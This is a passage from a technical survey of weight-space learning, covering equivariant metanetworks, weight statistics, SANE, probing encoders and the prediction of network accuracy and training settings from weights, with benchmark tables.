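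*Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) built these symmetries into message passing. The method relies on a canonical form that is the same for every rescaled version of a vector. A natural choice, described in *Symmetry-Aware Fully-Amortized Optimization with Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (2025), is x/|x|, the vector divided by its length. For example, the incoming weights (2, −1) and their doubled version (4, −2) both become (0.89, −0.45). Any function of the canonical form is therefore invariant to scaling. Multiplying the original vector by such a function gives a result that scales with the vector, so the result is equivariant.

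Messages between neurons are harder to design because they involve two neurons with different scaling factors. Suppose neuron i has factor qᵢ and neuron j has factor qⱼ. The weight from j to i is then multiplied by qᵢ/qⱼ. If j's features are multiplied by qⱼ, their product with the weight is multiplied by qᵢ, as a message to neuron i should be. The message can therefore be built from this product, but not from the sum of the weight and the features.

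Tran, Vo and colleagues did similar work in *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks* (2024), using shared coefficients instead of graphs. A monomial matrix has one nonzero entry in each row and column, so multiplying a vector by it reorders the vector's entries and can rescale them or flip their signs.

An attention head computes a query vector and a key vector for each token and compares queries with keys by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Navon and colleagues point out that reordering the columns of the query and key matrices in the same way leaves this sum unchanged. Dimensions within a head can be swapped, and so can whole heads, but moving a single dimension from one head to another generally changes what the network computes. Lim and colleagues therefore give each dimension a node with a feature that indicates its head. But if that feature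 is a fixed number for each head, it also puts the heads in an order, so the encoder could respond differently when two heads are swapped.

Reordering also covers only a small part of the weight changes that leave a standard attention head's output the same. If M is any invertible matrix, replacing the query matrix Q with QM and the key matrix K with K(M⁻¹)ᵀ preserves every attention score. The two factors of a LoRA have the same kind of ambiguity.

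### Permuted copies and alignment

An ordinary encoder can handle neuron order through augmentation or alignment. Augmentation trains the encoder on randomly reordered copies of each network so that it learns to ignore the order. Alignment puts every network's neurons into a common order before encoding, by searching for the reordering that brings its weights closest to those of a reference network.

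Navon and colleagues compared both with DWSNets. They trained one implicit representation per image, each from its own random seed. The task was to classify the stored image from the weights, with a chance accuracy of 10%.

| Encoder | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network on flattened weights | 17.6% | 19.9% |
| The same, with permuted copies | 29.3% | 22.8% |
| The same, after alignment | 59.0% | 47.8% |
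| DWSNet | 85.7% | 67.1% |

Augmentation does badly because there are far too many neuron orderings to sample. Zhou and colleagues found that ordinary networks struggled even to fit their training examples, especially when permuted copies were added. Alignment helps much more, but Navon and colleagues note that good alignments are hard to find, and harder still for larger networks and larger collections of them. Alignment is also imperfect, since the neurons of two networks trained from different seeds may not correspond closely. Fine-tunes of one base model need neither remedy because their neurons already share an order.

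The gap between equivariant and ordinary encoders is large enough to be convincing, but the smaller gaps between equivariant designs are much less so. Zhou and colleagues' full variant is mathematically equivalent to a DWSNet, yet it scored 92.5% on MNIST representations and 72.7% on Fashion-MNIST ones. The two groups prepared their collections separately and used their own training procedures, and those differences apparently affect accuracy as much as many of the architectural improvements that later papers report.

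Permutation symmetry doesn't account for all the variation between networks that store the same image. When Navon and colleagues trained a DWSNet on ten separately trained representations of each Fashion-MNIST image, accuracy rose from 67.1% to 75.1%. Kofinas and colleagues improved on DWSNets by up to 11.6 points on MNIST, but their accuracy was still lower than that of networks that classify the images directly. They suspect overfitting causes the difference.

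### What equivariant encoders can represent

Restricting an encoder to equivariant layers could prevent it from representing something useful. Dayan, Eitan and Maron (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Permutation-Equivariant Weight-Space Networks*, worked out when this happens for feed-forward subject networks. They first show that DWSNets, both variants of Zhou and colleagues' layer and the two graph approaches can all approximate the same set of functions of the weights. Neural functional transformers, which use attention, can approximate the same set if the biases meet a certain condition. The choice among these encoders should therefore depend on how much compute they need, how convenient they are and how well they train. The theory doesn't cover scale-equivariant encoders.

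Some properties depend only on the function that the subject network computes, such as its loss on a fixed test set or the class of the image it stores. The encoders can approximate any such property arbitrarily closely, provided that it varies continuously and the weights stay within a bounded region. The proof builds on a result of Navon and colleagues that a DWSNet can imitate running the subject network on a given input. If two subject networks compute different functions, their outputs differ on some input, so some encoder can distinguish them. A known theorem then implies that the encoders can approximate the property. Accuracy on a finite test set is not continuous, because it jumps whenever an image crosses a decision boundary, so the result covers only a smooth substitute for it.

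Other properties are invariant to reordering but depend on more than the function. Examples are the size of the weights and the curvature of the loss around them. So is the best guess at a training setting, at least when the random starting weights treat all neurons in a layer alike. Here the encoders can fail. Dayan and colleagues prove this with two networks whose weights are all 0 or 1 and whose second-layer matrices have different ranks, where the rank is the number of independent rows. The following pair of matrices shows the effect:

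- A has rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1), and its rank is 2.
- B has rows (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1), and its rank is 3.

Every row and column of both matrices contains exactly two ones. If all the neurons in each hidden layer also have equal biases and equal weights to the rest of the network, every neuron receives the same messages in both networks in every round. The encoder's output is then the same for both networks, so the rank can't be determined from it. The two networks compute the same function, as the earlier theorem requires.

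This failure disappears if every neuron in a hidden layer has a different bias. The encoder can then sort the neurons by bias, which puts every reordered copy of the network in the same order, and apply any continuous function to the sorted weights. Trained networks with ordinary numerical precision almost always meet this condition. Heavily compressed networks that store each parameter in a few bits may not, because many biases then have the same value. Distinct biases are a convenient condition, but others also work. Dayan and colleagues extend the argument to transformer weights.

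The limits are different when the encoder's output is a network. An encoder can predict which weights to remove if the biases are distinct. Editing the function that a network computes may fail, because the new function can be too complex for the encoder to represent in a network of the same size. For instance, zooming out from a stored image means adding surroundings that the original network didn't have to store. Dayan and colleagues prove that this restriction goes away when the networks are large enough.

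As a simple remedy, they also tested predicting eight edited networks and averaging their outputs. When the task was to thicken handwritten digits stored in implicit representations, this reduced the mean squared error of Lim and colleagues' design from 0.0196 to 0.0106, and that of DWSNets from 0.0229 to 0.0136. The best earlier result was 0.0160. The scale-equivariant encoder of Kalogeropoulos and colleagues scored 0.0189, so accounting for more symmetries gained little here. Training details can matter more, since Lim and colleagues had originally reported 0.0603 for their design.

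All these theorems concern whether a suitable encoder exists. They don't establish whether training will find it, how many subject networks training would need, or whether the encoder would work on networks made in another way. Navon and colleagues found DWSNets difficult to train on some tasks and suspect the cause was the lack of a good way to choose the starting weights.

### Memory

The number of learned coefficients in the smaller layer and in the graph encoders doesn't depend on the subject network's width, but memory use does. Each encoder layer stores several numbers for every weight, and a matrix between two layers of width n has n² weights, so doubling the width quadruples the memory. At 64 four-byte numbers per weight, one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes about 4.3 GB per encoder layer. Training normally keeps the values from every encoder layer to compute gradients, so an encoder with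 five layers would need over 21 GB for that one matrix. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, a single encoder layer would take about 1.8 TB.

The transformer version of Kofinas and colleagues' encoder needs even more, because it compares every pair of neurons, connected or not. A network with 11 layers of n neurons has 10n² weights but 121n² ordered pairs of neurons.

Zhou and colleagues said that the size of these stored values makes it hard to process very large networks. Lim and colleagues expected that their encoder could handle models with billions of parameters by using existing methods for graphs with billions of edges, but they had not tried this.

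## Encoders built from statistics, weight tokens and probes

An encoder doesn't need equivariant layers if its input is the same for every ordering of the neurons. Summary statistics of the weights have this property, and so do a subject network's outputs. Chunks of the weights change with the ordering, so developers who feed them to a standard transformer train it on permuted copies of the networks or align the networks first.

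### Summary statistics

Unterthiner and colleagues reduced each four-layer network in the Small CNN Zoo to 56 numbers, seven statistics for the weights and seven for the biases of each layer. The statistics are the mean, variance, minimum, 25th percentile, median, 75th percentile and maximum. An ordinary predictor, such as a set of decision trees, then maps these numbers to a property like accuracy.

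Reordering a layer's neurons moves numbers around within a matrix or a bias vector, and none of the seven statistics depends on where a number stands. Unfortunately, many changes that alter the function also just move numbers around. Take two possible weight matrices for a hidden layer with two inputs and two neurons:

- A has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1).
- B has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0).

Matrices A and B each contain two ones and two zeros, so both have mean 0.5, variance 0.25 and percentiles 0, 0, 0.5, 1 and 1. With ReLU, zero biases and output weights (1, 1), the network with A computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(y) and the network with B computes ReLU(x + y). For the input (1, −1), these networks output 1 and 0, respectively. A predictor that receives only the statistics must make the same prediction for both, however many examples it has learned from. Herrmann, Faccio and Schmidhuber (2024), in *Learning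 Useful Representations of Recurrent Neural Network Weight Matrices*, point out more generally that such an encoder can't approximate every function of the weights.

The 56 numbers predicted accuracy slightly better than the full list of weights did, so the information they leave out matters less for this task than one might expect. They also take little compute to process, since wider layers don't lengthen the list. Additional layers do lengthen it, so networks of different depths need an extra step. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) describes one such step, grouping the weight arrays by their role in the network and pooling the statistics within each group. The paper uses this encoder as a control, along with another that receives only facts about the architecture, such as depth and the number of parameters. A more elaborate encoder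 that doesn't beat these controls may have learned nothing from how the weights are arranged.

### Hyper-representations

Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth (2021), in *Hyper-Representations*, wanted richer features that they could learn without labels. They trained an autoencoder, which consists of an encoder that compresses its input into a short code and a decoder that reconstructs the input from the code. The version that worked best overall has these steps:

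1. Turn the weights of each neuron or filter into one token, using a learned linear map, and add a learned vector that marks the neuron's position.
2. Add one extra token, the compression token, and run a transformer over the sequence. Attention collects information from all the neurons in the compression token.
3. Shrink the final value of the compression token to a code z.
4. Reconstruct the full list of weights from z with a second transformer.

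The training loss has two parts. The reconstruction part is the squared distance between the original and reconstructed weights. For the contrastive part, Schürholt and colleagues alter each network in a batch at random in two ways, giving codes zᵢ and zⱼ, and add

−log [exp(s(zᵢ, zⱼ)/T) / Σₖ exp(s(zᵢ, zₖ)/T)],

where s is cosine similarity (measured after a small extra network), T is a constant and k runs over all the other altered networks in the batch. This term is small when two versions of the same network have similar codes and different networks have dissimilar ones. The total loss is β times the reconstruction part plus 1 − β times the contrastive part.

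The contrastive loss trains the encoder to give similar codes to permuted copies of the same network. Half the time, Schürholt and colleagues also set a random stretch of 3% to 30% of the weights to zero. On 1,000 networks with 100 parameters each, the R² for reconstructing unseen networks was 0.492 without alterations, 0.729 with permuted copies, and 0.841 with both permuted copies and erasing.

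That gain may not carry over to larger networks. The networks tested here have 16 inputs, four outputs and two layers, so if they have no biases, their 100 parameters imply five hidden neurons. Five neurons have 5! = 120 orderings, and Schürholt and colleagues used 120 permutations, which would be enough to cover every one. The networks in the Small CNN Zoo have too many orderings for any training set to cover.

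Accurate reconstruction was also a poor guide to how useful the codes were. With the reconstruction loss alone, reconstruction R² was 0.961, but a linear predictor using the codes scored only 0.689 for accuracy. With the combined loss, reconstruction R² fell to 0.841 and the predictor's score rose to 0.902.

On the four collections of the Small CNN Zoo, linear predictors of accuracy scored between 0.911 and 0.962 with the codes and between 0.785 and 0.829 with the statistics. Using a linear predictor favors the codes, because only they come from a large nonlinear encoder. Unterthiner and colleagues had scored 0.984 on the CIFAR-10 collection using the same statistics with decision trees. Schürholt and colleagues' test differed in that it included checkpoints from throughout training, but much of the codes' reported advantage could come from the choice of predictor. Learning the codes also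 took two to three days on a GPU and up to 65 million parameters, for subject networks with 4,970 parameters.

### SANE

A hyper-representation encoder accepts only one architecture and needs the whole network in memory at once. Schürholt, Mahoney and Borth removed both restrictions with SANE, which uses fixed-length tokens (*Towards Scalable and Versatile Weight Space Learning*, 2024).

They arrange each layer's weights as a matrix with one row per output channel, cut each row into pieces of the token length and pad the last piece with zeros. For example, if a convolutional layer has 16 filters of 144 weights each and a token holds 100 numbers, each filter becomes two tokens, the second with 44 weights and 56 zeros, and the layer becomes 32 tokens. A layer with 32 such filters would become 64 tokens of the same length. Networks of different sizes therefore differ only in how many tokens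 they have, which a transformer can handle. Each token also carries its position in the whole sequence, its layer number and its position within that layer.

A ResNet-18 has about 50,000 tokens, too many to train on at once, so SANE trains on short windows of consecutive tokens. Its memory use therefore depends on the size of the window, not the size of the subject network. The loss again combines reconstruction and contrastive terms, and it ignores the zeros used as padding. Schürholt and colleagues align all the networks before training, and the contrastive loss then compares a window from an aligned network with the same window from a permuted copy.

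To encode a new network, SANE aligns it, cuts it into tokens and processes these in slices. Each slice includes neighbouring tokens on both sides as context, and SANE discards the codes for these context tokens. It then averages the remaining codes to represent the network.

This average was no better than plain statistics as input for predictions. On ResNet-18s trained on Tiny ImageNet, linear predictors of accuracy scored 0.795 with SANE and 0.802 with statistics. On small networks trained on CIFAR-10, they scored 0.885 with SANE and 0.965 with statistics. SANE's clearer advantage is that its decoder can produce new weights, which is impossible with statistics.

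Schürholt and colleagues also tested whether one encoder works across architectures. They trained SANE on ResNet-18s and used it to encode ResNets and VGGs (an older convolutional design) of many sizes. The spread of each layer's codes, averaged over the network, correlated with the network's accuracy. However, they suggest this may be because larger models have more layers with high values and are usually more accurate. If so, the measure partly reflects depth, which is known without an encoder. Training on varied architectures is harder. According to *Learning Model Representations Using Publicly Available Model Hubs* (2025), learning from diverse Hugging Face models required significant changes to SANE.

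### Learned probes

A probing encoder runs the subject network f on a fixed set of inputs, called probes, and makes its prediction from the outputs:

ŷ = C(f(p₁), f(p₂), …, f(pₖ)).

Training adjusts the probes together with the predictor C. Gradients reach the probes through the subject networks, whose weights stay fixed. Neuron order causes no difficulty because it doesn't affect the outputs, and the pixels and classes have the same order in every network. Probes can also distinguish networks that statistics can't. The networks with matrices A and B give different outputs for the input (1, −1), but both output 2 for (1, 1), so the choice of probes matters.

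Kahana, Horwitz and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning*, found that training often produced poor probes. On implicit representations of Fashion-MNIST images, 128 learned probes gave 80.8% accuracy, while 128 random positions gave 85.6%. On CIFAR-10 classifiers, synthetic images of overlapping shapes did about as well as learned probes. They attribute this to overfitting, because training was free to adjust every pixel of every probe and produced noisy patterns that suited only the training networks.

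Their remedy, ProbeGen, produces every probe with one shared generator G, so that pᵢ = G(zᵢ), where zᵢ is a short learned code. The generator is a stack of linear layers with no activation functions between them. It can represent only what a single linear layer can, but training the stack by small gradient steps tends to favour simpler solutions. For images, the layers are convolutional, which makes neighbouring pixels in a probe more likely to be related.

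The table shows the 2024 comparison. The graph encoder is the transformer version of Kofinas and colleagues' design, and the last column covers CIFAR-10 classifiers with three to five layers.

| Encoder | MNIST representations | Fashion-MNIST representations | Small CNN Zoo, CIFAR-10 (τ) | Varied CIFAR-10 classifiers (τ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | 39.8% | 41.8% | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Graph encoder | 92.3% | 72.7% | 0.935 | 0.817 |
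| Graph encoder with 128 probes | 97.6% | 74.5% | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| 128 learned probes | 95.5% | 80.8% | 0.936 | 0.889 |
| ProbeGen, 128 probes | 98.4% | 87.7% | 0.957 | 0.932 |

ProbeGen also needed about 28 times less computation than the graph encoder on the Small CNN Zoo and about 3,000 times less on MNIST representations.

The results on implicit representations show little about interpreting weights, though, because running such a network at 128 positions returns 128 pixels of the stored image, and the predictor then classifies a partial picture. To predict accuracy, ProbeGen seems to rely largely on how confident the networks are. A predictor that received only the entropy of each output, a measure of how evenly the network spreads its probabilities over the classes, reached τ = 0.877 on the varied classifiers. A network that was confidently wrong would presumably mislead it.

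### Choosing the next probe from earlier answers

Herrmann and colleagues applied probing to LSTMs, a kind of recurrent network. They compared fixed probes with interactive ones, where each new input depends on the subject network's earlier outputs, and proved that interactive probing sometimes needs exponentially fewer inputs. The difference is like that between two ways of finding a hidden route through a maze with ten two-way forks on every path, where each probe reveals which way the route turns at one fork. Interactive probing can follow the route with ten probes. A fixed list would need a probe for each of the 512 possible final forks, because it is chosen before any turns are known. In the worst case, however, interactive probing has no advantage.

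One experiment used 1,000 LSTMs trained on 216 artificial languages. One of these languages contains the strings abbddd, aabbbcdddd and so on, always with one more b than a, one fewer c and two more d's. The encoder compressed each LSTM into 16 numbers, from which another network, the emulator, was trained to imitate the LSTM's behaviour. The emulator's loss was 0.015 with interactive probes, 0.023 with fixed ones and at least 0.043 with the four encoders that take weights as input, including a DWSNet. On LSTMs that classify rotated digits, the loss was 0.017 with both kinds of probes and 0.024 with the DWSNet.

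Training by imitation favours probing, because the code has to capture only the network's behaviour. When Herrmann and colleagues predicted accuracy, generalization gap and training step instead, the DWSNet performed most consistently. Interactive probes were harder to train, and did worse than fixed ones on the digit task when trained directly on labels.

### What probes miss

Probing cannot distinguish between two networks that compute the same function. It therefore cannot detect properties that depend on more than the function, such as which of two algorithms a network uses to get the same answers.

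A more serious problem for an automated interpreter is behaviour that no probe sets off. Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, prove that no finite set of probes can tell all ReLU networks apart. Suppose the probes are 0, 0.5 and 1. A network with three hidden neurons can compute

ReLU(x − 0.1) − 2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + ReLU(x − 0.3),

which is 0.1 at x = 0.2 and zero everywhere outside the interval from 0.1 to 0.3. All three probes return zero, as they would for a network that always outputs zero. More probes don't solve this, because a narrower bump always fits between them, and larger output weights can make it as tall as one likes. The bump works like a small backdoor. An encoder that takes the weights as input at least receives the numbers that produce it.

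The paper's title refers instead to networks with analytic activation functions such as tanh, which have no kinks. For these, almost any 2q + 1 probes are enough to identify the function, where q is the number of parameters. For a tanh network from the Small CNN Zoo, that is 9,941 probes, far more than the 128 in Kahana and colleagues' tests. Sarangi and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for ReLU networks. With enough random probes, any two networks that agree on all of them probably differ little on average. This doesn't rule out a backdoor, because a trigger that appears in one input in a million hardly changes the average.

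Recording the hidden layers' outputs as well reduces the number of probes needed. For feed-forward networks with activations such as tanh, slightly more probes than there are neurons in the widest layer are almost always enough to determine all the weights. But the order of the hidden outputs depends on the order of the neurons, so the encoder again has to account for permutations.

ProbeX (Horwitz and colleagues, 2025) multiplies a single weight matrix by probe vectors, which avoids the heavy computation of running a large model and taking gradients through it. *The Reference Matters* (2026) describes it as a method for models within one model tree. ProbeX's probes take weighted sums of the entries in each row rather than testing the model's behaviour, so they can miss changes that cancel out. For example, the probe (1, 1) gives 2 for both (3, −1) and (1, 1). Heo, Seo and Yoo (2026), in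 *What Linear Probes Miss*, added probes for the columns and for the similarities between rows and between columns. They report better results than ProbeX on ResNet-101s, vision transformers and Stable Diffusion LoRAs, including on layers where ProbeX did little better than chance.

### Choosing an encoder

Statistics are a sensible starting point because they take almost no compute and set a baseline that SANE often failed to beat. Probes suit properties of ordinary behaviour, if all the subject networks share the same input and output types. They can work through an API, without access to the weights. For hidden behaviour or training history, an encoder should take the weights as input, and equivariant designs preserve the most information. Equivariant designs have mostly handled small networks, but *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (2026) extends the graph approach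 to the symmetries of language models.

| Encoder | Data needed | Subject networks | Varied architectures | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics | labelled networks | any size | yes, with pooling across layers | very low | how the weights are arranged |
| Weight tokens (SANE) | unlabelled networks for the encoder, labelled ones for the predictor | trained on ResNet-18s | possible, but little tested | high to train; memory depends on the window | links between distant layers; invariance is only approximate |
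| Probes of the whole network | labelled networks that one can run; synthetic inputs can be enough | mostly small classifiers, implicit representations and LSTMs | yes, if inputs and outputs match | low for small networks, high for large ones | behaviour that no probe sets off; anything that doesn't affect the outputs |
| Probes of one matrix | labelled networks with a matrix of the same shape | ResNet-101s, vision transformers, LoRAs | no | low | the other layers; changes that cancel out |
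| Equivariant layers or graphs | labelled networks | mostly under 100,000 parameters | yes, with graphs | high; memory grows with the number of weights | little in principle, but training may not find it |

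## Predicting accuracy and training settings

Researchers still use Unterthiner and colleagues' experiment on the Small CNN Zoo as a benchmark for predicting accuracy from weights. *Quasi-Equivariant Metanetworks* (2026), for example, tests new encoders on 7,563 of the zoo's ReLU networks.

### The original experiment

For each of the four image datasets, Unterthiner and colleagues trained predictors on 15,000 networks and held out the other 15,000 or so. They compared a linear model, a feed-forward network and boosted trees (a sequence of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). For each predictor and kind of input, they tried 1,000 configurations, chose the best using only the training networks, and tested it once on the held-out networks.

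The trees did best on most inputs. These are their scores on the networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10:

| Input to the predictor | How many numbers | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Seven statistics for each layer's weights and biases | 56 | 0.984 |
| All weights and biases | 4,970 | 0.970 |
| Weights and biases of the final layer | 170 | 0.969 |
| Size (norm) of each layer's weights and biases | 8 | 0.960 |
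| Hyperparameters | 7 | 0.934 |
| Seven statistics for the whole network | 7 | 0.914 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 0.015 |

The reported squared errors imply that accuracy in this collection has a standard deviation of roughly 12 percentage points. An R² of 0.984 therefore means a typical error of about 1.5 points, compared with 2 points for predictions from the full list of weights and 3 for predictions from the hyperparameters.

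Hyperparameters alone predict accuracy very well, so a predictor could get most of its score by inferring them from the weights. But the layer statistics leave only about a quarter of the squared error that the hyperparameters leave, so they must also reflect how the particular training run went.

### Why 56 numbers beat 4,970

The statistics are computed from the weights, so they can't contain information that the weights lack. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest two reasons why they still work better than the raw weights. Finding a percentile requires sorting, which neither trees nor a modest feed-forward network can easily learn. And with only 15,000 examples, a predictor with 4,970 inputs has many more chances to pick up accidental patterns than one with 56.

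Permutation symmetry probably contributes too. A decision tree splits on one input at a time, such as whether the bias of neuron 7 exceeds 0.1. Neuron 7 has no fixed role, so the tree needs similar splits for every other neuron. A single split on the layer's maximum bias covers them all.

Keeping the layers separate matters a lot, since pooling them lowers R² from 0.984 to 0.914. The relationship is also far from linear, as the linear model scored only 0.727 with the same 56 numbers.

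### What the predictor responds to

Unterthiner and colleagues looked for a simple rule behind these predictions. Standard tools for ranking inputs by importance were inconclusive, so they inspected the CIFAR-10 networks by hand. Accuracy often rose with the range of the biases (the largest minus the smallest) in the first and last layers. Among networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, a threshold of 0.1 on the largest final-layer bias perfectly separated the strong networks from those near chance.

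All biases in this zoo start at zero, so a wide range means training moved them far from zero. The rule may just check whether the network learned anything. Unterthiner and colleagues do not claim that the rule is particularly significant and offer it as a source of hypotheses.

In a more revealing test, they took the predictor that receives all the weights and shuffled the individual values within each convolutional layer of the test networks, keeping weights and biases separate. Its predictions changed by only 1.3 percentage points on average. Unlike reordering whole neurons, which is harmless, this shuffling scrambles the filters and would ruin most working networks. The predictor must therefore rely mainly on the distribution of values in those layers and hardly at all on their arrangement. A predictor that receives only the statistics wouldn't change its answer at all. A good network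 ruined this way would keep its high predicted accuracy.

*When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) shows that summaries of a network's weights can predict its accuracy without predicting how it classifies particular images. A linear predictor that used each layer's norms, percentiles and singular values (which measure how strongly a matrix stretches vectors in different directions) estimated the accuracy of CIFAR-10 networks clearly better than a constant guess. But two summary-based predictors identified the class a network assigned to a particular image only 22.0% and 21.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for always guessing the network's most frequent class.

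### Transfer to other datasets and larger networks

Unterthiner and colleagues also tested each predictor, without adjusting it, on networks trained on the other three datasets. Kendall's τ ranged from 0.60 (trained on SVHN networks, tested on MNIST ones) to 0.80 (MNIST to CIFAR-10), compared with 0.85 to 0.93 when the dataset stayed the same. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.60 means that the predictor ranks 80% of pairs of networks correctly, and 0.80 means 90%. The predictors therefore transferred well to new datasets, though all the networks shared one small architecture and one range of settings.

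Transfer to a different architecture was weaker. The test networks were 216 ResNet-32s from Jiang and colleagues' collection, the best of which reach 100% training accuracy and 93% test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The predictor used only the final layer's 14 statistics, because their number is the same for any architecture.

| Kendall's τ | Standard width | Double width | Quadruple width |
|---|---|---|---|
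| Prediction and test accuracy | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| Prediction and training accuracy | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Training accuracy and test accuracy | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.64 |

At a τ of 0.28, the predictor ranks 64% of pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Anyone with the training images could do much better by ranking the networks on their training accuracy.

A change in width makes prediction worse even for plain feed-forward networks. A predictor trained on CIFAR-10 networks with 8 neurons per hidden layer reached a τ of 0.757 on networks with 16, 0.651 with 32 and 0.555 with 64. When the training and test networks had the same width, τ was above 0.92.

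### Training success and generalization

The most serious limit of these results is that the networks in the Small CNN Zoo did not overfit, so a predictor trained on them could not learn the difference between training and test accuracy. It learned to recognize whether training had succeeded, not whether a network generalizes. The ResNet results fit this explanation, because the predictions agree better with training accuracy than with test accuracy at every width. Unterthiner and colleagues also suspect that their predictors use training accuracy as a shortcut.

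Failed runs can also inflate R². Suppose half the networks in a collection have exactly 10% accuracy, and the other half average 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points. A predictor that outputs 10% for the failures and 50% for the rest has an R² of 0.97, although it can't rank any two working networks.

A predictor of generalization should be tested on the generalization gap (training minus test accuracy). Schürholt and colleagues found the gap harder to predict than accuracy across their 2022 zoos, and they describe predicting it for networks from a different zoo as very challenging. Part of the difficulty may be noise in the measured gaps used as labels. With 10,000 test images, a measured accuracy near 50% has a standard error of half a percentage point. If the true gaps are smaller than that, the labels are mostly noise.

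Jiang and colleagues predicted the gap in 2019 with a method that needs the training images. In each hidden layer, they estimated how far every training image lies from the boundary where the network would change its answer. A linear model then predicted the gap from the distribution of these distances. The idea is that a network that gets many training images right by only a narrow margin is more likely to fail on new ones. Unterthiner and colleagues point out that approximating the distances takes a lot of computation and may be inaccurate. The evaluation may also have had the leakage between random seeds discussed earlier.

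Martin and Mahoney developed measures that need neither images nor a trained meta-model. For each weight matrix W, they compute the eigenvalues of WᵀW, which are the squares of W's singular values, and fit a power law to the largest ones:

density of eigenvalues at x ∝ x^(−α).

When α is 2, doubling x divides the density by 4, and when α is 4, it divides the density by 16. A low α therefore means a heavy tail, in which a few directions are much stronger than the rest. A large matrix of independent, normally distributed numbers has no such tail, because its eigenvalues stop at a fairly sharp edge. Martin and Mahoney interpret a heavy tail as a sign of structure built up during training. They average α over the layers and expect better models to have lower averages. In one version, they weight each layer by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue.

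Unterthiner and colleagues cite these measures as correlating well with the performance of leading vision and language models. That makes them attractive for public models, which have no labelled zoo to learn from. But good public models also tend to differ from weaker ones in size and training data, so a correlation across them doesn't show that the measure detects generalization. The eigenvalues also describe each matrix separately. Reordering the rows of one matrix without making the matching change in the next can ruin the network, but it leaves the eigenvalues unchanged.

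### What equivariant encoders added

Zhou and colleagues compared their equivariant encoders with layer statistics on two of the zoo's collections. The scores are Kendall's τ:

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| Full equivariant variant | 0.934 | 0.931 |
| Smaller equivariant variant | 0.922 | 0.856 |
| Layer statistics | 0.915 | 0.843 |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 may be even smaller than it looks. Unterthiner and colleagues' trees scored 0.93 there using the same kind of statistics, which nearly matches the best equivariant encoder. The two groups may have tested on different networks, but a weak baseline could account for most of the improvement.

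The gain on SVHN is more convincing, because the original trees scored only 0.85. The full variant ranks about 97% of pairs correctly, compared with 92% for the statistics. This may be because SVHN's classes are not equally common, so the accuracy of a network that gives the same answer for every image depends on which answer it gives. The statistics don't show which output neuron has the largest bias, but the full variant keeps track of each one.

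Kahana and colleagues' ProbeGen, which runs the networks, later reached 0.957 on CIFAR-10. So without running the networks, it is hard to predict the ordinary accuracy of small networks much better than weight statistics do.

### Larger and wider networks

Graph encoders are computationally demanding, so most have been applied only to subject networks with tens of thousands of parameters. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2026) mentions one exception, an encoder that was trained on transformers with up to 1.6 million parameters and run on one with 111 million. For the largest model, it used only 5% of the connections and still took over ten seconds per prediction.

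Their own encoder starts with the full graph and shrinks it:

1. It passes messages between individual neurons for a few rounds.
2. It merges all the neurons of a layer or an attention head into one node, and all the connections between two such groups into one edge.
3. It passes messages on the smaller graph, and can merge layers into blocks in the same way.

Merging reduces the 589,824 connections in a 768 × 768 weight matrix to one edge, so additional rounds take very little compute. An encoder that merges each layer immediately with fixed statistics is almost the same as the statistics baseline, while one that never merges anything is an ordinary graph encoder.

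Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested how well it predicted generalization and robustness on new zoos of ResNet-18s and vision transformers with up to 86 million parameters. They report that it matched or beat ordinary graph encoders with less compute, and that the gains were largest when there were few training networks and on the larger transformer zoos. They also had it predict an upper bound on how much a network's output can change when its input changes slightly. This bound can be calculated exactly from the weights, layer by layer, so noisy labels can't explain a poor score.

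*Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (Ma, Dayan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of width by training on narrow networks and testing on wider ones. It starts from the fact that networks of different widths can compute the same function. In the nine-parameter network introduced earlier, hidden neuron 1 outputs 3 for the input (2, 1) and has an outgoing weight of 4, so it contributes 3 × 4 = 12. Replacing it with two copies that each have an outgoing weight of 2 gives 6 + 6 = 12. An ordinary graph encoder that sums messages would respond to the extra neuron, even though the function is the same.

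Their first remedy is to rescale the weights according to layer width and use averages instead of sums. A second set of changes makes the encoder respond similarly to networks that compute similar functions. Both improved predictions for wider networks on every task they tried. Results were best when the subject networks followed the maximal-update parameterization, which adjusts starting weights and learning rates to the width so that training proceeds similarly at every width. Performance then held up on networks up to 42 times as wide as those used in training.

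The results were worse under PyTorch's default settings, where Ma and colleagues' guarantees don't apply. This matters for public models, whose makers often don't document how they scaled their settings. Ma and colleagues also leave differences in depth to future work.

Most of these predictors estimate a network's current performance. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) instead predicts the later accuracy of a network that is still training, from its current weights and possibly earlier checkpoints. Such predictions could save compute by stopping weak runs early, but they need to improve on the simpler method of extrapolating the accuracy measured so far.

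### Recovering training settings

Eilertsen and colleagues predicted hyperparameters from weights. They trained 13,000 image classifiers with varied architectures and 3,000 with a fixed one, choosing the settings at random. Unlike Unterthiner and colleagues, they removed the failed runs before training their meta-models, so a meta-model couldn't score well by linking failure to a bad setting. They also balanced the classes, so chance accuracy is one divided by the number of options.

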